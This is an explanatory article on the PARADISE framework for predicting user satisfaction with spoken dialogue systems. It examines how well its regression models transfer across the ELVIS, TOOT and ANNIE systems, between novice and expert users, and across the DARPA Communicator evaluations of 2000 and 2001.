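# Do PARADISE models of user satisfaction carry over to other dialogue systems and other users?

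## How PARADISE predicts satisfaction, and what counts as a test of transfer

PARADISE (PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation) is a method for predicting how satisfied people are with a spoken dialogue system from measurements of their conversations with it. Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T Labs proposed it in *PARADISE* (1997). An evaluator asks a group of people to use the system and fill in a short survey after each dialogue. The evaluator then fits a linear regression, which predicts the survey scores from a weighted sum of measures such as dialogue length. The evaluator can use the fitted weights to score new dialogues without a survey. This is useful only if the weights still work when the system or its users change, and the research groups that have checked this have had mixed results.

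### Spoken dialogue systems in the late 1990s

A spoken dialogue system is a program that people talk to in order to get something done. In the late 1990s, people often phoned these systems to look up a train, find a restaurant or listen to email. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2000) describes in detail ELVIS, an AT&T email system with the usual parts. A speech recogniser matched the user's words against a limited grammar that changed as the dialogue progressed. A set of rules turned the result into a command, such as reading the messages from Kim. A dialogue manager chose the next move from a diagram of states, and a synthetic voice read it out. When the recogniser's confidence was low, ELVIS told the user that it had not understood. When the user stayed silent for too long, it listed what they could say.

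The designers had to choose how much control over the dialogue to give the user. ELVIS could ask whether to read or summarise messages, then whether to select them by sender or subject, then which sender. In Walker's example, the user needs four utterances to reach the right message this way. ELVIS could instead wait for the user to ask for Kim's messages directly, which takes two utterances but makes misunderstandings more likely.

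Researchers already had many measures for comparing dialogue systems. *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) lists completed transactions, number of turns, elapsed time, response times, error messages and many others. One older approach compared each of a system's answers with a key of correct ones, but this fails when two systems reach the same result in different ways. The other measures had no common scale. In 1995, Danieli and Gerbino compared two train-timetable systems, one of which asked the user to confirm what it had heard ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?") while the other included the confirmation in its next question. The first completed more transactions and needed fewer repairs, but its dialogues were about twice as long. Danieli and Gerbino could not say whether these gains mattered more than the extra length. A single score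 would settle this if someone could justify the weights. The proposal in PARADISE was to derive them from users' satisfaction.

### The performance function

Walker and colleagues define the performance of a system in a dialogue as

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

where κ (kappa) measures task success, each cᵢ is a cost of the dialogue, α and the wᵢ are weights, and N puts all the measures on one scale. The fitted equation is the performance function, and measures that come from the log or transcript of a dialogue go by the name of interaction parameters.

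To compute κ, the evaluator first writes the task down as a list of attributes and their possible values. For a small train timetable these are the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. Each test user gets a scenario, so the evaluator knows the right values beforehand and can compare them with the ones that the user and the system had exchanged by the end. P(A) is the proportion that match. P(E) is the proportion that would match by chance; the evaluator can estimate it by taking each value's share of the answer key, squaring it and adding up the squares. Then

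κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. In an invented example with 100 dialogues on each of two timetable systems, P(E) is 0.079 for both. System A has a P(A) of 0.795 and a κ of 0.777, system B a P(A) of 0.59 and a κ of 0.555. Misunderstandings that the user manages to correct along the way do not lower κ. They turn up among the costs.

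The correction for chance lets evaluators compare tasks of unequal difficulty. *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1998) applied the method to ELVIS and to TOOT, a train-timetable system. TOOT had lower raw agreement, but its values were harder to guess, and the two systems had about the same κ. The size of the correction also depends on how the evaluator sets up the table. The 0.079 above comes from pooling all fourteen values, as if a user might by chance get "morning" for a city. With the same invented data, calculating κ separately for each attribute gives system A about 0.70 on all four and system B between 0.33 and 0.48. Walker and colleagues mention in a footnote that pooling inflates κ. For ELVIS, Walker later replaced κ with users' own yes-or-no answers about whether the task was complete, because earlier results had suggested that these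 answers predicted satisfaction better.

The costs are divided into efficiency costs, such as elapsed time and number of turns, and quality costs, such as repairs, rejected utterances, requests for help and prompts after a silence. Recognition accuracy is also a quality measure, but higher is better, so it normally enters the equation with a plus sign. The ELVIS work measured accuracy by concept. "Read my messages from Kim" contains two concepts, the command and the sender, so a system that caught only the command scored 0.5. Walker chose these measures with other systems in mind. Because raw counts of rejections or help requests, like elapsed time, depend on how hard the task is, she added versions of the counts divided by the number of utterances in the dialogue.

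N is the z-score, N(x) = (x − x̄)/σ, where x̄ is the mean of the measure over the sample and σ is its standard deviation. In a second invented data set, of sixteen dialogues, the mean length is 38.6 utterances and the standard deviation is 18.9, so a dialogue of 23 utterances gets −0.83 and one of 10 gets −1.51. Normalizing puts seconds, counts and κ on the same scale, so the size of a weight shows how much its measure matters relative to the others. However, a z-score is meaningful only relative to the sample it was computed from. In a sample that averaged 15 utterances, the 23-utterance dialogue would have a positive z-score.

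The quantity to predict comes from a survey. ELVIS users answered nine questions after each dialogue:

- whether the voice was easy to understand
- whether ELVIS understood what they said
- whether it was easy to find the message they wanted
- whether the pace was right
- whether they knew what they could say at each point
- how often ELVIS was slow to reply
- whether it worked the way they expected
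- how it compared with touch-tone voice mail
- whether they would use it regularly when away from their desk

The user satisfaction score was the sum of the answers, each scored from 1 to 5. Hone and Graham later criticised this procedure because nobody had shown that the questions all measure the same thing. Walker gives the possible range as 8 to 40, which fits eight questions, not nine. TOOT's survey left out the comparison with voice mail, and *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (Hajdinjak and Mihelič, 2006) gives an eight-question version as the standard one. Nine questions would raise the maximum to 45, so anyone who applies predictions in raw points from one system to another has to check which survey each system used.

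Multiple linear regression then finds the weights that make the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual satisfaction as small as possible. In the set of sixteen invented dialogues, the number of utterances turns out not to be a significant predictor, partly because it has a correlation of 0.91 with the number of repairs. A second regression without it gives

Performance = 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs)

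and accounts for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. System A averages −0.44 on this function and system B 0.44, although B has the lower κ in this sample (0.66 against 0.83), because its dialogues contain far fewer repairs. The difference is not quite significant (p < 0.07). Since Walker and colleagues made the numbers up to explain the arithmetic, the 92% is no guide to what real data will give. On real ELVIS dialogues Walker got 39%, with four predictors.

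Hajdinjak and Mihelič point out a step missing from the early descriptions. The satisfaction scores also need normalising, and the evaluator should then convert each prediction back into survey points by multiplying it by the standard deviation of the observed scores and adding their mean. This is straightforward within one data set. It is difficult on a new system whose users have not been surveyed, because the evaluator must either take the mean and standard deviation from the old system or run the survey that the performance function was supposed to make unnecessary.

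### R² on training data and on new data

The usual measure of how well a regression predicts is the explained variance:

R² = 1 − SSE/SST

SSE is the sum of the squared prediction errors. SST is the sum of the squared differences between the true scores and their mean, which is the squared error from predicting that mean for every dialogue. On the data used to fit the weights, a least-squares regression with a constant term cannot do worse than predicting the mean, so R² lies between 0 and 1. On those data R² also equals the square of the correlation between predicted and true scores, so it makes no difference which of the two a paper reports.

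On new data, the squared correlation can differ from 1 − SSE/SST, so *Prediction Models*, a dissertation chapter from the Brazilian university PUC-Rio, treats the correlation as a separate measure. The squared correlation shows how closely the predicted and true scores follow a straight line, whatever its intercept or slope. It would be 1 even if the predictions fell in a perfectly straight line as the true scores rose. The formula 1 − SSE/SST depends on how far the predictions are from the true scores, and it has no lower limit.

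Suppose that a regression from system A predicts the satisfaction of five users of system B:

| Dialogue on system B | Predicted score | True score | Error | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 12 | 21 | 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 14 | 22 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 23 | 7 | 49 |
| 5 | 18 | 24 | 6 | 36 |

The true score is always 15 plus half the predicted score, so the squared correlation is 1. But SSE is 330, and SST, the sum of the squared distances of the true scores from their mean of 22, is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. So 1 − SSE/SST is 1 − 33, or −32, far worse than the 0 that results from predicting 22 for everybody.

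Normalising with system B's own means removes the error in level. Subtracting 14 from the predictions leaves −4, −2, 0, 2, 4, and subtracting 22 from the true scores leaves −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. SSE falls from 330 to 10, and 1 − SSE/SST rises from −32 to 0. SSE falls by 320 because the predictions were on average 8 points too low, and 5 × 8² = 320. The remaining 10 is an error in spread, since the predictions vary twice as much as the true scores. The full z-score removes that too by dividing each column by its own standard deviation. Both columns become −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1.41, and R² is 1.

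An evaluator can unintentionally hide errors in the predicted level of satisfaction by computing the z-scores of system B's interaction parameters from B's own means. The predictors then average zero on B, so the average prediction is "average satisfaction", however good or bad B is. If B's satisfaction scores are also converted to z-scores using their own mean, they average zero as well, and no error in level can appear. If the evaluator used system A's means instead, a system with overly long dialogues would get a lower prediction, which could be checked against the survey.

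A high positive correlation between predicted and actual ratings is enough to pick out the calls on system B that probably went badly. Deciding whether B is better than A, or good enough to put into service, requires accurate predictions of the level of satisfaction. An R² of 0.4 "on new data" may measure either, so readers cannot compare it with another paper's 0.4 unless they know which formula was used and which data the means came from. Engelbrecht and Möller (2007), in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, left out the z-score for a similar reason. They wanted to see how well a regression predicts the mean and standard deviation of the ratings.

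### Five kinds of evidence

A figure also depends on which dialogues it comes from. Papers on PARADISE report five kinds of evidence, listed here from the weakest test of transfer to the strongest: fit to the training data, a refit on new data, predictions for held-out dialogues, predictions for held-out users, and predictions for a held-out system.

Fit to the training data is hardly a test of transfer. The regression weights were fitted to those same dialogues, and R² on them cannot fall when the evaluator adds another predictor, even a worthless one. With twenty candidate measures and a few dozen dialogues, some measures will look useful by chance. *Prediction Models* criticises PARADISE for covering only training data, which is fair to the two case studies of 1998 but not to Walker's later ELVIS work. In 1998 Walker and colleagues did describe a proper test, which was to put a better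 speech recogniser into the system, bring in new users, and see whether performance rose by the predicted amount. They could not run it because they had no better recogniser.

A refit estimates the weights again on a second system or group of users. If recognition accuracy gets a large weight both times, that is some reason to think it matters generally. Walker and colleagues warned in 1997 against carrying a performance function over to other systems or tasks, and recommended repeating the estimation on many of them to see which factors recur. Hajdinjak and Mihelič made this kind of comparison between two versions of a weather service. Such a comparison is informative about the weights, but it doesn't test prediction, because the second equation was fitted to the second set of scores and its R² again measures fit to training data. Two refits can even agree on every standardised weight while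 the first equation's predictions for the second system are off by eight points, as in the example above.

To test prediction, Walker fitted the ELVIS function to a random 90% of the dialogues and predicted satisfaction in the other 10%, repeating this ten times. The average R² was 37% on the training part and 38% on the held-out part, so the function had not overfitted. She concluded that it would generalise to new ELVIS dialogues. However, she split the data by dialogue, and each of the 73 users had three, so nearly every held-out dialogue had at least one other by the same person in the training part. This overlap matters less because the equation has no term for who is speaking, but a user's accent, patience and generosity with high marks are likely to affect all three dialogues. The result is therefore better evidence that the function can predict satisfaction for more calls from the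 same people than for calls from strangers.

Engelbrecht and Möller closed that gap by predicting each person's ratings from a regression trained on everyone else's. In their experiment, 28 people held 84 dialogues with a system that controls lamps and a video recorder. R² was 0.580 on the training data and 0.202 on people left out of it. They give no formula for the second figure, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from predictions that were consistently too high or too low. Their experiment counts as a transfer test, which means applying a regression with its weights unchanged to users or a system absent from the training data.

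Predicting satisfaction for a held-out system is the hardest test, and the closest to what an evaluator with a new product and no survey needs. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a new system tends to bring new users and a new task, and a drop in accuracy does not show which change caused it. Testing on a new configuration of the same system, such as one with a different voice, is a milder version. Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000), in *Developing and Testing General Models of Spoken Dialogue System Peformance*, tested their models across systems, experimental conditions and user populations, and reported that the models generalised well across the two systems studied. Möller (2005), in *Towards generic quality prediction models for spoken dialogue systems*, found that changing either the user group or the system configuration significantly affected how accurate the predictions were.

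## ELVIS, TOOT and ANNIE: training on some systems and testing on others

Most of the favourable evidence on transfer comes from one group at AT&T. Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000), in *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, fitted regressions to dialogues with three telephone systems and tested them on held-out dialogues. They concluded that the models "generalize well across the three systems", although Walker and colleagues had advised caution about such generalization three years earlier. The results are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. A regression fitted to data from an email system predicted satisfaction with a train timetable system better than it had fitted its own training data, but one fitted to data from novices barely predicted experts' satisfaction.

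### The three systems

The AT&T group began work on ELVIS, the email system, with a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a person plays the part of the system. Six people phoned in for their email. The group drew on their dialogues to choose which functions to build: finding messages by sender or subject, summarising a folder, reading a message aloud, repeating it and giving help. Walker describes one task the group later gave test users. The user is at home in the morning and will go straight to a meeting on arriving at work. Kim has promised to send the time and place, and the user has to get both from the inbox. Each user did three tasks, each in a different inbox.

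ELVIS could lead the user question by question (system initiative) or leave the user to make requests (mixed initiative). It could summarise a folder by both sender and subject, choose one of them according to the context, or ask the user which to use. When several messages matched a request, it could read out the first, only list them, or list them and tell the user what to say next. Walker had ELVIS pick among these options at random and keep to each choice for the rest of the dialogue. She wanted the data for Q-learning, in which a system learns from results which choice to make. The variety also helps in fitting a regression, which can't reliably estimate the weight of a measure that hardly varies.

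Walker, Fromer and colleagues (1998), in *What Can I Say?*, found that mixed initiative was more efficient than system initiative, but that users preferred system initiative. In an earlier comparison, *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, Walker, Hindle and colleagues (1997) gave each user three successive tasks with one of the two versions, to separate the effect of the strategy from that of the user's experience.

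TOOT gave callers Amtrak train times that it looked up on the web. *Evaluating response strategies in a Web-based spoken dialogue agent* (1998) describes an experiment with two versions of TOOT, one "literal" and one "cooperative". The literal version kept closely to the question, while the cooperative one was meant to give more helpful answers. Users carried out a set of tasks with each version. Differences between the dialogues came from a combination of factors, including the response strategy.

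ANNIE handled voice dialling and messaging. Kamm, Litman and Walker used it in 1998 to study whether a web tutorial could help novices, and they also collected dialogues with experts. The tutorial improved novices' experience of the system. This was to be expected because systems of the time accepted only a narrow range of utterances, and people who did not know the limits had more rejections and longer dialogues.

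According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), the three systems together supplied 544 dialogues and 42 hours of speech. That is between four and five minutes per dialogue. The list of candidate measures was longer than in the first PARADISE papers and included how often users interrupted the system, cancelled an operation or asked for help.

### Why rates should carry over better than raw counts

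In their case studies of ELVIS and TOOT, Walker and colleagues argued that evaluators must take the same measures on different tasks to generalise about what matters. However, the same measure can mean different things on two systems. Five minutes may be quick for going through an inbox but very slow for placing a phone call.

Bruninghaus, Soller, Bell and other students at the University of Pittsburgh wrote course notes on the journal study. According to these notes, Walker, Kamm and Litman dealt with this by favouring normalised measures of quality, and thought that measures of efficiency were unlikely to generalise. "Normalised" here means counts divided by the length of the dialogue, not z-scores.

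An invented example shows the problem with raw efficiency measures. Email dialogues last 300 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and a regression fitted to them gives elapsed time a weight of −0.3. Calls to a dialling system last 90 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30. If the evaluator uses the email system's mean and standard deviation to normalise the dialling calls, the average call has a z-score of (90 − 300)/100 = −2.1, which adds 0.63 to its predicted satisfaction. A dialling call of 150 seconds is two standard deviations slower than usual for that system and has probably gone wrong, but its z-score is still −1.5, so the regression adds 0.45 to its predicted satisfaction as if it were fast.

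The evaluator could instead use the dialling system's own mean and standard deviation. The average call then scores 0, and the slow call scores +2 and loses 0.6. This ranks the calls sensibly but, like any z-score computed from a system's own data, doesn't show when a system is slow overall.

Rates avoid part of this problem. An email dialogue with 3 rejections in 30 utterances and a dialling call with 1 rejection in 10 both have a rejection rate of 10%. The evaluator can therefore use one mean and one standard deviation for both systems, and a system that rejects too much will still show up as worse than the other.

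Walker gives another reason to distrust efficiency measures, which is that more effort doesn't reliably lead to more success. She cites evidence that making users confirm every utterance lowers satisfaction without necessarily raising task completion.

Using rates also assumes that users react to the proportion of utterances that go wrong, which may not hold for very short dialogues. A caller may barely remember one rejection in a four-utterance call, a rate of 25%, but may be infuriated by three rejections in a row during a long email session, even if the rate is only 10%.

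Antonio Roque, one of the Pittsburgh students, suggested fixing efficiency measures by adjusting them for the task, much as κ adjusts agreement for chance. The evaluator would compare the elapsed time with the minimum or average time for the task. An average taken from the system's own dialogues has the same defect as the system's own z-scores. A minimum worked out from the task itself avoids this defect, but someone would have to define it for every task.

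### The transfer tests

The following figures are from Walker, Kamm and Litman, as reprinted in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*. The last column is √(1 − R²), using the test R². It gives the typical size of the prediction errors as a percentage of the errors from predicting the test group's mean satisfaction for everyone.

| Training dialogues | R² on training data | Test dialogues | R² on test data | Remaining error |
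| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of dialogues from all three systems | 0.47 | The other 10% | 0.50 | 71% |
| 90% of ELVIS dialogues | 0.42 | TOOT | 0.55 | 67% |
| 90% of ELVIS dialogues | 0.42 | ANNIE | 0.36 | 80% |
| Novices | 0.47 | ANNIE experts | 0.04 | 98% |

The survey's table does not give the formula for the test R². If R² is 1 − SSE/SST, the percentages are exact. If it is a squared correlation, they describe the error after correcting the predictions for level and spread, and the uncorrected error could be larger. For the two tests on a new system, it is therefore unclear whether the ELVIS regression predicted the level of satisfaction correctly or only the order of the dialogues.

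The first row is the weakest test of transfer, although its figures look the most reassuring. All three systems appear in both the training and test data, so the regression is never tested on an unfamiliar system. The test data contain only about 54 dialogues. The survey gives a standard error of 0.035 for the test figure, which is larger than the gap between 0.47 and 0.50, so the difference is not evidence that the regression performs better on new data. The row does show that the regression had not overfitted. Pooling the systems may also have made prediction easier. If one system had poor recognition and dissatisfied users, a regression could explain some of the variance by separating that system from the others, even if it could not rank the dialogues within any system by user satisfaction.

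The second and third rows are real transfer tests. A regression trained without any data from TOOT, the train-timetable system, explained 55% of the variance in satisfaction with it, and the same regression explained 36% for ANNIE, which handles voice dialling and messaging. One of the Pittsburgh students also quotes 55% for "the ELVIS model", which matches the TOOT result. Both results are far better than predicting the mean for everyone, and they are the best support for the claim that the models generalise. The survey concludes more cautiously that the model generalises to other systems "to a certain degree", with high variability.

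It would be a mistake to conclude that the ELVIS regression was more accurate on TOOT than on ELVIS. R² compares the errors with the spread of the true scores, so it can rise or fall when the errors stay the same. Suppose the typical error is 5 survey points on every system. R² is then 1 − 25/(spread)², with the spread expressed as a standard deviation:

| Spread of true scores (points) | Typical error (points) | R² |
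| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 6.6 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 6.25 | 5 | 0.36 |
| 5.1 | 5 | 0.04 |

These spreads are invented, but all are plausible on a survey that runs from 8 to 40. Even if the regression's errors stayed the same size, modest differences in how much users' scores varied would be enough to produce every ELVIS R² in the results, and even the R² for experts. Checking whether this happened would require the prediction errors in survey points, which R² doesn't show.

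A transferred regression should also be compared with one fitted to the new system itself. A transferred R² of 0.36 on ANNIE would be a small loss if a regression fitted to ANNIE's own dialogues reached only 0.40, but a considerable one if it reached 0.60. The reprinted results do not include this comparison, and they test transfer only from ELVIS to the other two systems. ELVIS was perhaps the most favourable system to start from, because its random choices produced such varied dialogues. A regression fitted to a narrower system and applied to email might do worse.

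Eric Williams, another of the Pittsburgh students, thought that similar figures across domains suggested "equally poor prediction". His argument partly rests on mistaking the percentage of variance explained for the percentage of dialogues classified correctly. But his complaint still holds, because a regression can have similar R² on training and test data and be mediocre on both. With an R² of 0.42 and a spread of 6 points, the typical error is still about 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to sort a large batch of calls into likely good and bad ones, but not to judge any single call with confidence.

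### Novices and experts

The last row of the results is a clear failure, because an R² of 0.04 means that the regression fitted to novices predicted experts' satisfaction barely better than the experts' average score would have. If the figure is a squared correlation, the correlation was only 0.2 in size and could have been positive or negative. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* calls this a negative result for transfer between user populations. Walker and colleagues say in their summary that they tested across user populations, but their claim that the models generalise well refers only to the three systems.

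One of at least two possible explanations is that experts and novices care about different things. A novice may be pleased just to reach the right person, however much time or effort the call took. Someone who uses the system every day may care more about speed, and may be irritated by a long help message that a novice would appreciate. If so, the model's weights are wrong for experts, and more data from novices will not help.

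The other explanation is that experts vary too little. They know what the system accepts, so most of their utterances fall within its grammar and recognition should be good in nearly every call. If the regression depends mostly on recognition accuracy, it will predict similar satisfaction for all experts. Their actual scores may also be similar, since almost all of them will give a high mark to a question such as whether they knew what to say. Any remaining differences would come from things the regression does not measure. The weights could then be correct and R² would still be close to zero. The evaluator could check whether the regression predicts higher average satisfaction for experts, by about the right amount, as a sound regression should even if it cannot rank them.

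The comparison may also involve more than expertise. The survey describes the test group as ANNIE experts but the training group only as novices. If those novices came from all three systems, most of the training dialogues may have been about email and trains, so the task changed as well as the users. The change of task was probably not the main cause of the loss, because the ELVIS regression reached 0.36 on ANNIE, but these figures are not enough to separate the effects of the two changes. The meaning of "expert" is also a little uncertain, because the survey defines the two groups by how much instruction they had received, then refers to the experts as experienced users. Instruction and experience could affect satisfaction quite differently.

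Whichever explanation is right, the result matters for any system that people use repeatedly. Most evaluators recruit people who have never used the system, because such people are easy to find. As those people get used to it, they become more like the group on which the regression failed.

### Linear models and regression trees

Walker, Kamm and Boland also compared linear regressions with tree-based models in their two-system paper. A regression tree sorts dialogues into groups and uses each group's mean satisfaction as its prediction. To build the tree, the algorithm tries splitting the dialogues at different thresholds on the available measures and picks the split that leaves the smallest squared errors. It then splits the resulting groups in the same way until further splits are no longer worthwhile.

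A small invented tree might first split dialogues by whether the user completed the task. It predicts a satisfaction score of 20 points if the user failed. It splits the remaining dialogues at a recognition accuracy of 80%, predicting 26 points below that threshold and 33 above it. In this tree, good recognition raises predicted satisfaction only when the user has completed the task. A linear regression without extra terms cannot represent this, because it adds the same amount for each improvement in recognition whatever else happened.

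Trees and linear regressions also go wrong in different ways on a new system. Suppose that recognition there is above 80% in every dialogue and that every user completes the task. The invented tree then predicts 33 points for everyone, which is a reasonable guess at the overall level of satisfaction but useless for ranking dialogues. This is likely to happen with expert users, who may fall almost entirely within one branch of a tree grown on novices. A linear regression still predicts different scores for 85% and 95% recognition, which helps if the relationship remains linear in this range. If it doesn't, the predictions can be far too high, even above the survey's maximum.

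Walker, Kamm and Boland reach a favourable conclusion about transfer for both kinds of model and do not rank them. The three-system study states the same conclusion in almost the same words. Both papers describe the models as "a first approximation towards a general performance model", which is a more modest claim than "generalize well" alone.

### Unstable predictors

Walker, Kamm and Litman chose their predictors by stepwise regression. The usual forward version starts with no predictors, repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit, and stops when no remaining measure passes a significance test. Some versions also drop earlier predictors that have become redundant. Roy Wilson objected in the Pittsburgh notes that the result can depend on the order in which measures enter and on the threshold for entry, so a measure may appear in one model but not in another. Hajdinjak and Mihelič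 later listed predictor selection among the issues that users of PARADISE had neglected.

The danger is greatest when measures overlap. Amy Soller pointed out in the same notes that quality and efficiency are not independent, because fewer errors mean fewer repetitions and therefore shorter dialogues. Suppose that repair rate correlates with satisfaction at −0.50, dialogue length correlates with it at −0.48, and the two correlate with each other at 0.90. Repair rate alone accounts for 25% of the variance in satisfaction. Adding length raises this to about 25.5%, so a stepwise procedure would normally leave length out. In another sample from the same system, length could easily have the slightly stronger correlation with satisfaction, and the procedure would then leave out repair rate instead.

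Which measure the regression selects makes little difference on the original system, where either gives nearly the same predictions, but it can make a large difference on another system. If TOOT's dialogues were long because callers listened to lists of trains, length would no longer indicate repairs, and a regression that happened to have selected length would predict low scores for satisfied callers. Preferring rates to efficiency measures reduces this risk but does not remove it, because rates can also be correlated with one another.

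Wilson's objection applies mainly to claims about which measures matter. The figure of 0.55 on TOOT is a measured result for one particular regression, however arbitrarily that regression was chosen. But instability weakens the reason to expect that another regression, fitted to another sample of ELVIS dialogues, would have done equally well.

### What the systems had in common

ELVIS, TOOT and ANNIE had different purposes, but they came from the same laboratory and ran on the same platform. Walker describes it as a general-purpose platform to which designers added the rules and functions for each application. This made the measures unusually comparable. For example, the same kind of recogniser rejected utterances on ELVIS and TOOT, and the logs recorded those rejections in the same way. An evaluator who applies a regression to another company's system cannot assume this. The other recogniser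 may reject utterances more readily, or the other company may count turns differently, and the old weights would then apply to measures that have the same names but are not equivalent.

The surveys were also nearly the same. Users rated whether the system had understood what they said, and their answer counted toward the satisfaction score, which the regression then predicted partly from how well the system had understood them. Some relation between the two is therefore built into the method and would reappear on any system with the same survey. The relation still has some value, since being understood is part of satisfaction and the remaining questions cover other matters. But it probably makes transfer look somewhat better than it would with a survey that asked only whether people would use the system again. Williams wanted separate predictions for each question, which would have shown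 how much of the transfer came from this one.

Bruninghaus wondered whether speech recognition dominated evaluations in this period so much that everything else about the systems became secondary. If she was right, a regression could carry over from email to trains largely because both systems misrecognised speech in similar ways, and it would show little about how users judge dialogue design. Her explanation would also make it easier to reconcile the AT&T results with later German experiments, in which regressions lost much of their accuracy on unseen users and systems. To separate the effect of a shared platform from a general relation between dialogue measures and satisfaction, researchers needed systems that different groups had built for the same task, with different recognisers, and evaluated with the same survey.

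## DARPA Communicator: one kind of task, nine systems and two years of data

In the Communicator programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, different groups built dialogue systems for the same task, planning trips by phone. Paid users called these systems in 2000 and 2001 and filled in the same survey after each call. Researchers fitted a PARADISE regression to each year's dialogues. The same four factors mattered most in both years, but their weights changed considerably. None of the Communicator papers discussed here tested one year's regression on the other year's dialogues.

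### The evaluations of 2000 and 2001

In *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues describe the problem the programme hoped to solve. A traveller on the way to Denver airport has ten minutes to arrange flights, a car and a hotel for a string of meetings in California, and to email colleagues about a clash in the schedule. Nine sites each entered one system in June 2000: AT&T, BBN, Carnegie Mellon University, IBM, Lucent Bell Labs, MIT, MITRE, SRI and the University of Colorado. All except MITRE took part again in 2001.

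The systems typically used different speech recognisers, dialogue managers, synthetic voices and travel databases, according to Walker, Passonneau and Boland in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*. They shared an underlying architecture and a standard logfile format, and a committee from all nine sites chose core measures that every system could log in the same way. This makes the data a better basis for general claims than the dialogues with ELVIS, TOOT and ANNIE, which all came from one laboratory. But every system had the same purpose, so the data can't show whether a regression carries over to another kind of task.

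In 2000, the plan was for 72 people to call all nine systems once each within a few days. Seven of each user's nine trips were fixed, and the user chose the other two. The fixed trips were simple one-way or round trips, presented in a table. Many users just read the entries aloud, including dates in the form "Wednesday, October 11th, 2000". The evaluation produced 662 dialogues, between 60 and 79 for each system.

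The 2001 evaluation ran for six months and was meant to be more realistic. The organisers recruited people who travelled at least six times a year and assigned each of them to one system. One group, called SHORT users, phoned four times to plan real trips. The other group, called LONG users, made ten calls: four for fixed trips, four for real ones, then two more for fixed trips. Four of the six fixed trips had several legs and required a car and a hotel. Users listened to a recorded description of each fixed trip instead of reading a table, and received a bonus for completing an itinerary. Of the 1,242 resulting dialogues, 694 were about real trips, 350 about complex fixed trips and 198 about simple round trips. In *Effects of Word Error Rate in the DARPA Communicator Data*, Sanders, Le and Garofolo (2002) add that the 2001 users could be non-native speakers of English and could call from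 mobile phones or speakerphones. In 2000 the organisers had wanted only native speakers on ordinary corded phones.

The survey was shorter than the one for ELVIS. Users rated five statements from 1 to 5:

- it was easy to get the information they wanted
- the system was easy to understand
- they knew what they could say at each point
- the system worked the way they expected
- they would like to use it regularly

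The user satisfaction score was the sum of the survey answers and could range from 5 to 25. Unlike the ELVIS survey, this one did not include a question about whether the system had understood the user. That question probably made satisfaction with ELVIS easier to predict from recognition accuracy.

Sanders and Le (2004), in *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator*, also found a problem with one of the remaining statements, "easy to understand", which they thought was meant to measure the quality of the synthetic voice. If so, people who called the same system repeatedly in 2001 should have given about the same answer each time, but they did not. Answers to two other statements, about how easy the task was and whether the user knew what to say, accounted for over 46% of the variance in answers to this one. Users seem to have marked the voice down when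 the call went badly. Sanders and Le decided to measure satisfaction only by whether people would use the system regularly.

### The two equations

Walker and colleagues give these weights for the two years:

| 2000 measure | Weight | 2001 measure | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task completion (annotators' judgement) | 0.43 | Task completion (from users' reports) | 0.32 |
| Sentence accuracy | 0.21 | Sentence error rate | −0.17 |
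| Task duration | −0.15 | Task duration | −0.44 |
| Duration of system turns | 0.14 | Words per system turn | 0.41 |
| – | – | Overlaps between system and user speech | −0.15 |
| – | – | Words per user turn | 0.04 |
| **Explained variance** | **38%** | **Explained variance** | **27%** |

The 2001 equation was refitted to the 2001 dialogues, so the fall from 38% to 27% shows only that a linear regression described the second set of dialogues less well than the first. It does not measure a loss in transfer. The 27% does suggest an upper limit on transfer. If the measures had been identical in both years, the 2000 equation could have explained at most 27% of the variance in 2001, because the 2001 weights fit those dialogues best. It is unknown how far below 27% the 2000 equation would have fallen.

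Walker and colleagues attribute the lower fit to greater variability in 2001, when the trips differed more in difficulty, there were two groups of users, and people kept using one system for months. But a wider spread of satisfaction scores by itself raises R², so some of the new differences between calls must have affected satisfaction in ways the equation missed. The length of the trip is a likely example. Twelve minutes is a long time to spend booking a simple round trip but may be reasonable for three flights, a car and a hotel, and the equation lowers predicted satisfaction equally for both calls.

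The four main factors recurred, which is evidence that they matter on travel-planning systems in general. Walker and colleagues had asked for this kind of evidence in 1997. The factors' weights are harder to compare, partly because the measures changed.

In 2000, annotators at AT&T judged whether the caller had completed the assigned trip, some other trip or none. They separated the first two because some callers seemed to have accepted the wrong trip after repeated recognition errors. In 2001, the measure combined the user's report with what the trip required. A call scored 0 if the user completed nothing, 1 if they completed only a flight itinerary, and 2 if they also completed the car and hotel arrangements. Two of the systems could not book cars or hotels, and no call to either scored 2. So a user who wanted only a flight and got it apparently scored 1, the same as a user who also wanted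 a hotel but didn't get one. This measure could therefore have had a different weight in the model than the 2000 measure, even if users cared just as much about success.

The positive weight on words per system turn in the 2001 equation is surprising, because few people would expect callers to prefer a system that talks at length. In the companion paper, *DARPA Communicator*, Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues suggest that instructions and descriptions of itineraries tend to be long. A high average would then often mean that the system had got far enough to offer a flight. Sanders and Le give this some support. They left the measure out of their own regressions for task completion because systems normally read back the whole itinerary once the user had completed the task, which made the measure partly a result of success.

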